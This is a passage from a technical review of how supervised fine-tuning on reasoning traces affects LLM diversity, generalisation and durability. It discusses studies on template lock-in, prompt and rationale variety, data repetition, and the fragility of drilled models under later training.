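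Raising the temperature restored little of the lost variety. Going from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the entropy of complete games by 0.73 for the original model but by only 0.09 for the one fine-tuned on single moves without traces. This is compatible with the first-token result, because raising the temperature affects a confident model differently from drawing evenly from its top few candidates. If one move is 1,000 times as probable as another at temperature 1, it is still about 200 times as probable at 1.3, whereas drawing evenly gives each of those candidates the same chance. Sha and colleagues didn't draw evenly from the model's top moves, so the missing moves could have been either heavily suppressed or lost.

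## Paraphrased reasoning, mixed formats and a single consistent style

Rewording a rationale takes much less work than finding a second method, because any capable language model can paraphrase a whole dataset without new mathematics. Varying the wording or layout may not be enough to prevent lock-in, though, since the paraphrase of the theatre solution goes through the same 120 and 200 as the original. If it were enough, developers would have an easy defense. Some researchers also recommend the opposite, writing every rationale in one consistent style.

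### Templates in a letter puzzle

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch on an artificial task, so they knew everything the models had seen. Each problem consists of a short string of letters and a list of operations to apply in order. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. For APPL with F1 and then F2, the rationale is the intermediate string NCCY and the answer is CCYN. The models solved every test problem that used the same operations in the same order as training.

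The models failed on new sequences. In one test, the training problems used F1 then F2, F2 then F1, and F2 twice, and the test problems used F1 twice. The model always wrote the correct intermediate string but almost always gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model following the most similar sequence from training, F1 then F2. For APPL, that sequence gives CCYN instead of the correct answer, APPL. The few correct answers came from strings like ANAN, where the wrong second operation happens to give the right result.

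Another model was trained only on F1 followed by F2 and tested on F2 followed by F1. All of its answers were right, but all of its intermediate strings were wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the model could repeat the trained sequence and still reach the right answer, writing NCCY where the correct intermediate string was PPLA. This is a clear case of template lock-in, and a filter that checks only answers, like STaR's, would accept every output. Zhao and colleagues then replaced F1 with an operation that reverses the string, so that the order affected the result. The intermediate strings and the answers were then both wrong every time.

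The models sometimes transferred to new combinations. When training covered three of the four combinations of F2 and the reversal, they got the full solution right on 7% to 9% of problems with the fourth. Some of that may be luck, because a model that shifts the letters where it should reverse them a second time is still right on one four-letter string in 26.

The models generalized just as poorly to new lengths. After training on four-letter strings, they solved no problems with three or five letters, and they often added or dropped letters to produce a four-letter solution. They also failed on problems whose number of operations did not appear in the training data. With dataset size fixed, a larger share of one-step problems improved performance on one-step problems and worsened it on two-step problems.

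Two changes to the data did help. The models quickly learned the new sequence when it made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning examples. Replacing the padding around each training string with other training text improved performance on new lengths, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the model seeing a wider range of lengths. Both changes add variety to the problems without rewording the solutions.

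This study's "format" tests change the question rather than the rationale, by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens in the prompt. Accuracy fell as the noise increased, and insertions did the most damage. But some of these failures would happen to any reasoner, because deleting a letter from APPL, for example, also removes information needed to solve the problem. Changes to the letters and operations reduced accuracy much more than changes to the rest of the prompt, as one would expect if lost information were part of the cause.

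### From toy models to pretrained ones

Several of the other tests are also unfair. A model trained only on F1 has had no training examples that use the label F2, and the prompt doesn't define it, so failing on F2 doesn't show that the model can't reason. The informative tests are those that put familiar operations in new combinations or a new order.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical bound. If B is the largest possible loss and Δ is the total variation distance between training and test problems (0 when the distributions are identical, 1 when they don't overlap), then with probability at least 1 − δ

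test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/2n),

where n is the number of training examples. For a sequence of operations that never occurs in training, Δ is 1, and the right-hand side is at least twice the largest possible loss. The bound therefore allows failure on new problems but doesn't predict it. A model that had learned each operation separately would satisfy it without making any errors.

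A more serious objection is that training a model from scratch on one sequence doesn't require it to learn anything more general, whereas pretrained models have seen many kinds of problem. To address this, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the puzzle. Both scored 100% on familiar sequences, but on new combinations of familiar operations, LLaMA scored 8.5% and Qwen close to zero. After training on two-step problems, neither could solve the simpler one-step problems.

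This answers part of the objection, because broad pretraining did not prevent lock-in. However, both models answered at random before fine-tuning because the labels were meaningless to them, and everything they learned about the task came from one narrow dataset. The result shows that narrow SFT can cause lock-in even in a capable model. It is weaker evidence for the paper's general claim that chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage, because reasoning models train on far more varied data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles may not capture the richness of natural language and that nobody outside the companies knows what data commercial models were trained on.

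### Prompts that vary in meaning

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) test prompt variety directly and trace much of the memorization in SFT to training prompts that never change. Their work is part of a debate over how SFT compares with reinforcement learning (RL), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) summed up a widely held view in the title *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*.

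One task is Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always called the moves up, down, left and right. When a test prompt renamed them, for instance to 1, 2, 3 and 4, models trained on answers alone scored 0%. In a "fake" version, the prompt asked for numbers but the game accepted only the old words, and the success rate was 93%, so the models could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the instructions and giving the answers they had learned.

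To fix this, Lin and colleagues named the moves with four random words in each training example and explained the words in the prompt. They also trained on rationales instead of bare answers. The table gives success rates for the Qwen model.

| Training | Trained type of puzzle | Renamed moves | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, fixed prompt | 98% | 0% | 64% | 35% | 19% |
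| Answers, varied prompts | 91% | 84–92% | 53% | 33% | 9% |
| Rationales, fixed prompt | 100% | 22–80% | 53% | 57% | 28% |
| Rationales, varied prompts | 100% | 97–100% | 74% | 58% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55–76% | 34% | 36% | 10% |

Varied prompts almost completely solved the problem of renamed moves, but alone they did not help with harder puzzles. Rationales helped on puzzles with two boxes, and combining them with varied prompts also helped on larger grids. The pattern was similar in a card game where players combine four numbers to make 24. Varying the values of the face cards taught the models to use the stated values, but models trained on answers alone still solved at most 1% of five-card problems. Training on rationales raised this to 18–29%.

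In these experiments, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning in nearly every case. The main exception was Llama on five cards, where SFT scored 23% and reinforcement learning scored 37%. But the comparison is not quite fair to reinforcement learning. The rationales came from a Qwen3-8B model trained with reinforcement learning on each task, so SFT gained some of the benefit of that training. The reinforcement learning baseline for Llama solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles, which suggests that its training went badly. Lin and colleagues also picked the best checkpoints by their average on the test measures.

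Unlike a paraphrase, each new set of words also changed which answer was correct, so the model could succeed only by reading the instructions. If the prompts had described the moves in a hundred different ways but always required the word "up", the model could still have ignored the description. Variety works here because a part of the prompt that used to be constant now contains information the model needs.

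Factors other than prompt variety also affect how well SFT generalizes. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that performance in other domains can fall at first and then recover with longer training, so a comparison that stops early may underestimate SFT. Low-quality solutions hurt reasoning in other domains, while verified long rationales improved it, though safety declined alongside these gains.

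In *ALERT*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OPT models on ten datasets and tested them with five prompt templates. Models trained with explanations overfitted to the training format less than models trained without them. Yu and colleagues credit the variety of the explanations, but they compared explanations with no explanations, so the benefit may have come from having explanations at all.

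### Paraphrasing the rationale

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2-27B paraphrase human-written solutions and told it to keep them correct and add no new details. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the original solutions, the paraphrases, or new solutions written by Gemma that reached the right answer.

| Model and test | Human solutions | Paraphrased human solutions | Gemma's own solutions |
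|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 17% | 20% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH | 30% | 37% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-2B, MBPP | 22% | 28% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MBPP | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MBPP | 28% | 46% | 47% |

Paraphrasing helped in every case, and on MATH the 9-billion-parameter model scored higher after training on the paraphrases than on Gemma's own solutions. Each score is the highest the model reached on the test at any point in training, which somewhat inflates all the results.

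The experiment shows that wording affects competence, but not that varying the wording does. Each problem still had one rationale, and a single model had rewritten them all, which probably made the style more uniform. Chandra and colleagues think the paraphrases work because they are closer to what the student model would have written. However, the measured change was small. The base model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, fell from 3.996 to 3.873, or about 0.03 in average loss per token. The rewriting could also have helped in other ways, such as making the solutions easier to follow.

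The SFT loss suggests that training on several paraphrases of each solution would still make other methods less probable. In the theatre example, training on one day-by-day text did this to the tickets-first method. Ten paraphrases of that text have the same effect on the two methods, because all ten use the day-by-day method. They do make any one wording harder to memorize, because the model has to spread its probability over all ten.

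Paraphrases might indirectly help a model keep a second method, if they stop it from tying its choice of method to incidental features of the text. The fine-tuning runs by Dang and colleagues offer little support for this, since diversity collapsed even though the training questions were rephrasings.

Optimism about paraphrases usually comes from research on factual knowledge. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about invented facts into a model's training data, either as exact repeats or as paraphrases. The model forgot the facts faster after exact repeats than after paraphrases. By analogy, a model might remember a method longer if it learns it from several wordings rather than one.

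The analogy between paraphrasing facts and paraphrasing rationales may hold for competence, but it probably fails for exploration. Paraphrases help the model separate a fact from its wording because the fact stays the same in each version. Paraphrasing a rationale does the same for its method, so the model learns that method more firmly. This is useful if the method always works, but otherwise the paraphrases could worsen the lock-in while making the model's outputs look more varied.

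### Varied wording with a narrower meaning

Released models show this combination of varied wording and narrow meaning. Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3 using four measures of diversity, each applied to 16 outputs per prompt.

The measure of wording counts distinct word sequences of one to five tokens. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so the count needs an adjustment for length. With N distinct sequences among C in total, and a vocabulary of size V, the score is

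N / (V · [1 − (1 − 1/V)^C]).

The denominator is the number of distinct items one would expect from C random draws.

The main measure of diversity in meaning is the average cosine distance between embeddings of the outputs. The Vendi score uses the same embeddings to estimate the effective number of different outputs. It equals exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the pairwise similarity matrix after it is divided by the number of outputs. For sixteen outputs, the score ranges from 1 if they are identical to 16 if they are completely unrelated. The last measure uses a classifier that judges whether one output implies or contradicts another, and a score above 1 means contradictions predominate.

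Over 15 tasks, the average distance in meaning fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for the version trained to reason at length, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, while the variety of wording stayed level or rose. The pattern reversed during the final stage of reinforcement learning, when this model's wording became more uniform on nearly all tasks and its range of meanings widened slightly on most. A developer who monitored only distinct word sequences would have misread both changes.

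Sixteen outputs that are all 0.12 apart would have a Vendi score of about 1.9, so a score of 1.8 doesn't mean that the model has about two distinct answers. The score also isn't independent evidence, since it comes from the same embeddings as the average distance. The classifier still found more contradiction than agreement between the reasoning model's stories, so the stories differed in what happened even though their embeddings were close. Ju and colleagues showed that embeddings of whole solutions are poor at detecting differences of strategy in mathematics. Karouzos and colleagues measured only the final responses, not the reasoning traces.

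To test whether the response format caused the narrowing, they also made the reasoning model answer without its usual trace. Accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on geometry problems from MATH, but the answers were no more varied in meaning. This suggests that the narrowing is in the weights and that changing the format at test time doesn't undo it.

Voting among 16 samples improves accuracy less when the samples differ little in meaning. On GSM8K, voting added 0.4% to the reasoning model's accuracy and 24% to the base model's, though the reasoning model was already at 93% and had little room to improve. Two versions of Olmo 3 provide a more informative comparison because both solved about 49% of MATH algebra problems. Voting added 15% for the version whose correct solutions were twice as diverse, and 7% for the other.

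The format of the prompt can matter more than the format of the response. Chat models receive each request inside a fixed template that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five models the bare instruction without this template. By their measures of meaning and topic, the outputs became more diverse in 41 of 45 comparisons. Replacing the usual markers with meaningless ones increased diversity only a little, and even with plain speaker labels, the outputs were less diverse than with the bare instruction. The tasks were mostly stories, everyday questions and invented news, so the results may not extend to methods for solving problems.

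However, Yun and colleagues also found a benefit of consistency. When they fine-tuned one model with several prompt formats, testing it in the same format as the training helped on GSM8K and on following formatting instructions, but made little difference on questions that mainly tested knowledge.

### Prose and programs in one training set

Changing a solution's format can do more than changing its wording, because a computer does the arithmetic when the solution is a program. In *MAmmoTH*, Yue, Qu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on a large collection of mathematics problems, some with prose solutions and some with programs. Training on both kinds gave higher average accuracy than training on either alone. At test time, the model first wrote a program, then solved the problem in prose if the program didn't run.

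That second step is a rare case of switching formats when the first one fails. But the switch was triggered by a rule outside the model, which responded to crashes and could not detect a program that ran but gave a wrong answer. The mixture also contained more examples than either part, so the gain may not come from variety. Unlike two prose paraphrases, prose and code have different strengths, since code calculates reliably and prose can handle questions that are hard to formalize. The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues showed that coverage also depends on how the two formats are distributed among the problems.

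### The case for a consistent style

Arithmetic provides the clearest argument for a fixed format. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2023) trained small models to add, with the same sums written in several formats. In ordinary notation, the first digit of the answer in 58 + 67 = 125 depends on the carries from all the later columns. If the model writes the answer in reverse, as 5, 2, 1, each digit depends only on one column and one carry. Models needed far fewer training examples to learn addition with reversed answers than with ordinary ones, and fewer still when the examples included written-out steps.

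A good format makes each step easy to determine from what the model has already written, as the reverse solutions did in the graph task. Mixing in ordinary notation would make the first digit hard to predict again. The study compared one format with another, so it supports choosing the format well but doesn't show that uniformity itself helps. The models also couldn't reliably handle numbers longer than those in training, much like the models in the letter puzzle.

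*SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to general instruction tuning. It ranks training examples by how consistent their responses are in style. On coding and open-ended questions, fine-tuning on the most consistent 0.7% of a dataset sometimes matched or beat fine-tuning on all of it. A plausible reason is that less of the training goes toward predicting which style comes next.

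Solutions can share a consistent style and still use different strategies, though. Both solutions to the theatre problem can start by defining their quantities, put one calculation on each line and end with the same sentence. SCAR selects pairs of one instruction and one response, so its results aren't evidence against giving each problem two methods in a uniform layout. That combination would keep the style easy to learn and still give the model more than one method to use.

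Evidence from small models mostly supports simple rationales, though it is often cited in favor of uniform ones. Li, Yue, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that models with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long rationales or from those of much larger teachers, and often learned more from shorter ones. Mixing long and short rationales, or rationales from large and small teachers, worked better than using either kind alone. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) also describes small models as struggling with expert formats they can't easily reproduce, but as background to its method, not as a result.

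*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about long rationales. It compares SFT on reasoning traces from two teachers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b. Models trained on the DeepSeek traces reached a much lower training loss but did worse on reasoning benchmarks. Removing the DeepSeek traces that frequently branched into new lines of reasoning improved scores by an average of 3.6% on five benchmarks.

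This result supports simpler traces, but branching within one trace is different from having several traces that each follow one method to the end. It also complicates Chandra and colleagues' explanation. They took a low initial training loss as a sign that rationales suit the student, but here the students learned less from the rationales they fitted best. The findings don't contradict each other, because the two losses come from different stages of training, but neither loss is a reliable way to choose rationales.

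### When one procedure should win

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose each solution takes ten steps, and dividing a fixed budget among three formats lowers the accuracy of each step from 99% to 95%. The model with one format then completes 90% of its solutions without a mistake, and the model with three formats completes 60%. Suppose also that the single format doesn't work on a share u of the problems, while the mixed model always picks a format that does. (This is generous to the mixed model.)

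With one attempt per problem, the mixed model wins only if 0.60 > 0.90 × (1 − u), so u must be above about one third. With three independent attempts and a checker that recognizes a correct answer, the mixed model solves 94% of problems, and the single-format model solves 99.9% of those that its format suits. The mixed model then wins if u is above about 6%, because extra attempts make up for careless mistakes but not for an unsuitable method.

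One procedure should therefore beat a mixture when it works on every problem the model will face, when the model is small or the training budget is tight, and when the model gets a single attempt in the same format as in training. Addition meets the first condition because the column method works for every pair of numbers, so u is zero and the mixture is not worthwhile however many attempts the model gets. By contrast, when the moves in Sokoban were renamed, the learned response was wrong on every puzzle (u was 1), and the model trained on fixed prompts would have scored 0% however often it tried.

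## The same solutions repeated, or a new one at every visit

Each extra pass over a fixed set of rationales makes it easier for a model to recite their exact wording. STaR's models memorized their stored rationales this way, and coverage fell with more passes in several of the fine-tuning runs described earlier. Yet some well-known recipes for teaching a model to reason repeat a small dataset on purpose. The s1 recipe makes 5 passes over its worked solutions and LIMO makes 15, and neither uses more than a thousand solutions. Repetition often gives better results than new data right after training, but it can give much worse results after a further stage of training.

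### Many passes over few solutions

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared repeated examples with new ones at a fixed number of weight updates. They fine-tuned three base models on long rationales from Olmo 3's public training dataset, which covers mathematics, code, instruction following and conversation. They updated the weights after every example, so 51,200 updates could mean one pass over 51,200 examples, 16 passes over 3,200, or 128 passes over 400. Every run of a given model used the learning rate that had worked best for a single pass, which if anything favored training without repetition.

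The table shows results for Olmo3-7B, averaged over two years of the AIME competition and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Pass@n allows 16 attempts on AIME and 4 on GPQA. The last column is the share of tokens in the training texts that the model ranks as most probable.

| Passes | Examples | Accuracy | Pass@n | Training tokens predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
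| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 40.1% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 54.1% | 84.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 68.5% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 73.7% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 71.5% | 100.0% |

Accuracy more than doubled between 1 pass and 32, and pass@n rose by 34 points. Ren and colleagues independently found the same advantage when they trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 640 updates. Training on 2,500 examples eight times beat training on 20,000 examples once.

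The gains stopped roughly when the model had memorized its training texts. Meanwhile, its loss on held-out rationales from the same dataset kept rising, which is usually a sign of overfitting. Kopiczko and colleagues therefore recommend adding passes until the model predicts nearly all of its training tokens. They consider it an open problem why memorization coincides with better reasoning.

Repetition eventually hurt the other two models. Qwen3-4B's accuracy peaked at 29.1% with 8 passes and fell to 12.4% with 128, while its pass@n fell from a peak of 50.7% to 37.6%. For Qwen3-8B, pass@n fell from 70.9% with 16 passes to 61.4% with 128. So the loss of coverage seen in other fine-tuning studies may appear here too, but later. The dataset also shrank to 400 examples as the number of passes rose, so too little data could be part of the cause.

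New data still helped when the rationales were good. In separate runs on mathematics problems with solutions by Qwen3-8B, increasing the number of examples from 400 to 1,600 while keeping 16 passes raised accuracy from 26.1% to 35.5%. With solutions by the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the same change had almost no effect (20.6% and 20.8%).

### Finishing an answer

Much of the advantage comes from finishing more outputs. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its outputs after a single pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes. The rest ran into the 30,000-token limit, and an output with no final answer counts as wrong. The model may therefore have scored higher because it learned to stop, without reasoning any better.

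A breakdown of the GPQA results allows a partial check.

| Passes | Outputs finished | Correct, of all outputs | Correct, of finished outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

Accuracy among finished outputs hardly changed, so nearly all of the gain on this benchmark came from finishing more often. The comparison is slightly biased against the repeated runs, because a model that finishes only 31% of its outputs probably finishes those for the easier questions. So keeping the same accuracy over three times as many outputs may reflect some real improvement.

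Pass@n can also rise because a model finishes more of its outputs. If it finishes 24% of them, 16 attempts give it about 4 chances to be right. If it finishes 89%, they give it about 14. Such a rise is weak evidence that the model explores more approaches, and Kopiczko and colleagues don't report how varied the solutions were.

Their test with incorrect rationales also suggests that the content of the texts mattered less than one might expect. They split Qwen3-8B's solutions by whether the final answer was right, then trained Olmo3-7B for 16 passes on either 400 right solutions or 400 wrong ones. The model trained on wrong solutions scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, 33.3% on AIME 2025 and 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 37.3%, 34.2% and 23.4% for the model trained on right ones. One explanation they suggest is that the wrong solutions came from harder problems. A wrong solution can also contain many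 sound steps, and it shows just as well as a right one how to reason at length and then stop.

They interpret the repetition advantage as the result of training bringing out abilities the pretrained model already had. If this is right, the scores measure how reliably a model uses those abilities at handoff, after reasoning training ends and before any later training begins. The scores don't measure how long the improvement lasts.

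### Three models, equal at handoff

Developers often train a released reasoning model further, for example to follow everyday instructions. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) studies how repeating the same solutions in training affects whether a model's reasoning survives this later step. The starting model is Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solves 94.7% of 221 test problems from MATH-500 when it reasons. The training texts are the model's own correct solutions to other mathematics problems. They teach it nothing new, so any later difference between the trained models must come from how training presented the solutions.

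Three models each received 140 updates of 32 examples, or 4,480 readings of a solution.

| Model | Problems | Solutions | Readings of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 579 | 579 | about 8 |
| Once-trained | 4,480 | 4,480 | 1 |
| Fresh-solution | 579 | up to 8 per problem | about 1 |

Unlike the once-trained model, the drilled model trains on the same texts repeatedly, and it trains on far fewer problems. Either difference could cause the damage, and the fresh-solution model separates the two. It trains on the drilled model's problems in the same order and equally often, but with a different correct solution at each visit. It should do as badly as the drilled model if the damage comes from having too few problems, and as well as the once-trained model if the damage comes from repeating the same texts.

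Sheikh then trained all three on unrelated material. The realistic version was one pass over 8,544 everyday instructions with human-written answers, at the learning rate used for the reasoning training. Two stress tests used 20 updates at three times that rate, one on the same kind of instructions and the other on short programming puzzles. The puzzle answers showed no reasoning, so this training rewarded skipping it. The table gives accuracy on the mathematics test.

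| Model | Handoff | One pass over instructions | Stress test, instructions | Stress test, bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 94.7% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

At handoff, the models were indistinguishable by accuracy. Afterwards, only the drilled model had fallen behind, and it ended well below the base model, which had received no reasoning training. The fresh-solution model stayed within a point of the once-trained model in every column. Repeated training on the same texts therefore caused the damage, and the small number of problems did no harm.

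Because the models start from slightly different scores, Sheikh compares how much each score changed. After the pass over instructions, the drilled model's score fell 9.4 points, from 95.4 to 86.0, while the once-trained model's rose 0.2. The difference is 9.6 points, with a 95% interval of 6.9 to 12.4.

The s1 and LIMO recipes train a model repeatedly on the same solutions from a stronger model, so Sheikh ran the experiment again with solutions written by gpt-oss-120b. The model trained on repeated solutions fell from 95.0% to 33.7% in the first stress test and to 1.1% in the second. The model that got a new solution each time it returned to a problem scored 95.4% in both tests.

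### How much the damage varies

The learning rate of the later stage matters more than its length. At the learning rate used for the reasoning training, the drilled model's extra loss on the instructions stayed between about 10 and 13 points, whether the stage had 20 updates or 267. At three times that rate, the extra loss was 36.2 points after 20 updates and 55.2 after 60.

The damage also depends on the number of passes, but it doesn't grow evenly with them. After 3.3 passes, the 9-billion-parameter model had lost almost nothing on either stress test, scoring 94.0% and 92.8%. Its performance collapsed somewhere between 3.3 and 7.7 passes. Two other models had already declined by 3.3 passes. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 16.6 points in the bare-answer test, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano lost 25.8 points in the instruction test. A number of passes that is safe for one model may therefore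 not be safe for another.

Repeating the whole experiment gave an effect in the same direction each time, but its size varied widely. Over four sets of drilled solutions, the extra loss in the instruction stress test was 12.6, 36.2, 48.9 and 61.1 points. At the gentler learning rate, it ranged only from 13.1 to 17.8 points over three runs. Sheikh therefore makes claims only about the effect's direction, not its size. The study recorded its predictions and thresholds before each experiment, a safeguard that is rare in this literature. Of the 70 predictions, 17 failed, mostly on a side task in arithmetic, while those about rereading and fresh solutions held.

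Some stress tests were hard for every model. In the instruction test, the untrained 35-billion-parameter base model fell from 96.0% to 48.1%, so the drilled version's 50.8% can be compared only with the once-trained version's 91.0%. The one-pass result on the smaller model is the better guide to ordinary practice, but it comes from one dataset and one learning rate.

All of these results also come from LoRA adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small addition to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + UV, where U has 32 columns and V has 32 rows in most of these runs. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Adapters four times as large caused slightly more damage, but nobody has tested whether the pattern holds when training changes all the weights.

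### Sharpening without repetition

Rereading makes a model more certain of choices it already favored. To measure this, Sheikh takes solutions written by the base model and calculates how much less probable they are under the trained model. For a solution with tokens y₁, …, y_T, the measure is

B = (1/T) Σₜ [log p_base(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p_trained(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)].

B is zero if training left the base model's reasoning untouched. It is 0.0004 for the once-trained and fresh-solution models and 0.111 for the drilled model, so the drilled model makes the average token of a base solution about 10% less probable. Of this change, 63% occurs at positions where the drilled model still ranks the same token first but gives it a higher probability. The less likely tokens that the base model sometimes chose are only about half as probable as before.

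This looks like the start of the narrowing that leads to lock-in, and it could also explain the fragility. To test whether it does, Sheikh narrowed a model without repeating any text. This sharpened model trained on the same 4,480 problems as the once-trained model, about once each, but on solutions the base model had sampled at temperature 0.5 instead of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 become 0.9 and 0.1. Training on these samples makes the model's most likely choices even more likely.

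The sharpened model had a B of 0.082, about three-quarters of the drilled model's. It scored 93.1% before the two stress tests and 95.0% and 92.4% after them, so it was about as durable as the once-trained model. Sharpening to this degree does not by itself make reasoning fragile.

This result counts against the idea that variety in a model's outputs protects it. A model with noticeably less variety held up just as well, provided it had never reread a text. The control does not rule the idea out, though, because Sheikh did not check that the sharpened model had narrowed in the same places as the drilled one, and a threshold could lie between 0.082 and 0.111.

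Rereading also fits the model closely to a few hundred particular texts, though this is far from complete memorization. The drilled model gives each token of its training solutions a typical probability of 76%, compared with 64% for the base model. It ranks 90.7% of those tokens first, compared with 85.1% for the base model. Sheikh raises the untested possibility that the drilled model's accuracy depends on a narrow setting of its weights that any later update disturbs.

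### Suppressed or lost

A model can lose accuracy because it no longer reasons or because it reasons badly. The instruction stress test stopped all the 9-billion-parameter models Sheikh checked, including the base model, from reasoning on their own, and they solved at most a third of the problems when left to answer freely. The accuracies above therefore come from runs in which the evaluation opens the reasoning section for the model. This restored the accuracy of every model except the drilled one.

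The drilled model started reasoning but stopped early. After the bare-answer test, its typical response was 103 tokens long, compared with 1,294 for the once-trained model. Sheikh added "Wait" whenever a response ended early, up to eight times. This recovered 41% of the extra loss after the instruction test but only 6.5% after the bare-answer test. In the experiments on mixed modes, forcing a different first token brought back many suppressed solutions, but no such prompt was enough here.

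A little more training was. Sheikh trained the broken models on the base model's correct solutions to new problems, 32 per update.

| Drilled on | Damaged by | Before | 1 update | 2 updates | 5 updates | 20 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions | Instructions | 59.3% | 84.7% | 90.3% | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Own solutions | Bare answers | 22.5% | 51.0% | 79.5% | 92.8% | 93.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b's solutions | Instructions | 33.7% | 76.4% | 87.1% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
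| gpt-oss-120b's solutions | Bare answers | 1.1% | 21.6% | 70.5% | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Five updates use 160 examples, far too few to teach competition mathematics from scratch. In the first row, they raised the score from 59.3% to 93.9%, closing 98% of the gap to the once-trained model's 94.7%. Twenty updates on the base model's reasoned replies to ordinary chat requests, which contained hardly any mathematics, also brought the two models trained repeatedly on their own solutions back to 94.0% and 92.3%.

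Sheikh concludes that later training suppressed the skill without erasing it, and withdraws an earlier reading of the "Wait" experiment as evidence of lost competence. LoRA may make this result more likely, because it leaves the base model's weights intact. Whether the skill is suppressed or erased makes no practical difference to someone who fine-tunes a drilled model without knowing that it needs repair.

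### Replaying the old solutions

Another remedy is replay, which mixes some of the earlier training data into the later stage. Sheikh tested it in a later stage of 60 updates on instructions at the gentler learning rate, replacing 2 of the 32 examples in each update with solutions from the model's own reasoning training. Replay reduced the drilled model's extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. It also worked for the model drilled on gpt-oss-120b's solutions.

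The replayed texts were the same solutions the drilled model had already trained on about eight times, so replay doesn't need new text. It used 120 examples over 60 updates, about as many examples as the later repair needed, and both remedies refresh the model's ability to reason. But nobody has tested replay in the harsher stages, and someone who adapts a released model may not have its original training data.

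Showing the model a new solution at every visit to a problem is a defense applied in advance, so it doesn't depend on what later users do. It requires up to eight correct solutions per problem instead of one, but these take little effort to produce when the model can write them itself and a program can check the answers.

### A procedure the model hadn't mastered

In the experiments so far, the base model could already solve the problems. To see what happens when training teaches something new, Sheikh had the model multiply two five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens. The base model could often do this with four times as many tokens, but it succeeded only 0.2% of the time within the limit, so it had to learn a more efficient procedure. A program wrote the training solutions, and the three models again differed only in how training presented them. The later stage was the gentle version,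 with 60 updates on instructions.

| Model | Handoff | After later training | Points lost | Share of its skill lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 37.9% | 26.6% | 11.3 | 30% |
| Once-trained | 66.3% | 50.8% | 15.5 | 23% |
| Fresh-solution | 58.1% | 38.7% | 19.4 | 33% |

Here repetition hurt learning before handoff. The drilled model learned much less than the others. It lost the fewest points afterwards, but it also had the fewest to lose. Fresh solutions raised accuracy at handoff by 20 points over rereading, but they no longer protected the model later. After the instruction stress test, all three models solved less than half a percent of the problems.

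The number of problems also mattered. With only 579, the fresh-solution model was 8 points behind the once-trained model at handoff and 12 points behind after later training. In the mathematics experiments, a new solution to an old problem had been as good as a new problem, but that was not true here, where the model had to learn a procedure. One artificial task isn't enough to establish when new solutions can replace new problems, but the result does mean that the finding about fragility applies to skills a model already has.

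### Repeated data before reinforcement learning

Sheikh's later training stages do not involve mathematics, but in many pipelines the next stage is reinforcement learning on the same kind of problem, which might strengthen the skill. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, studied this sequence with models of up to 12 billion parameters, scoring them on seven mathematics benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning.

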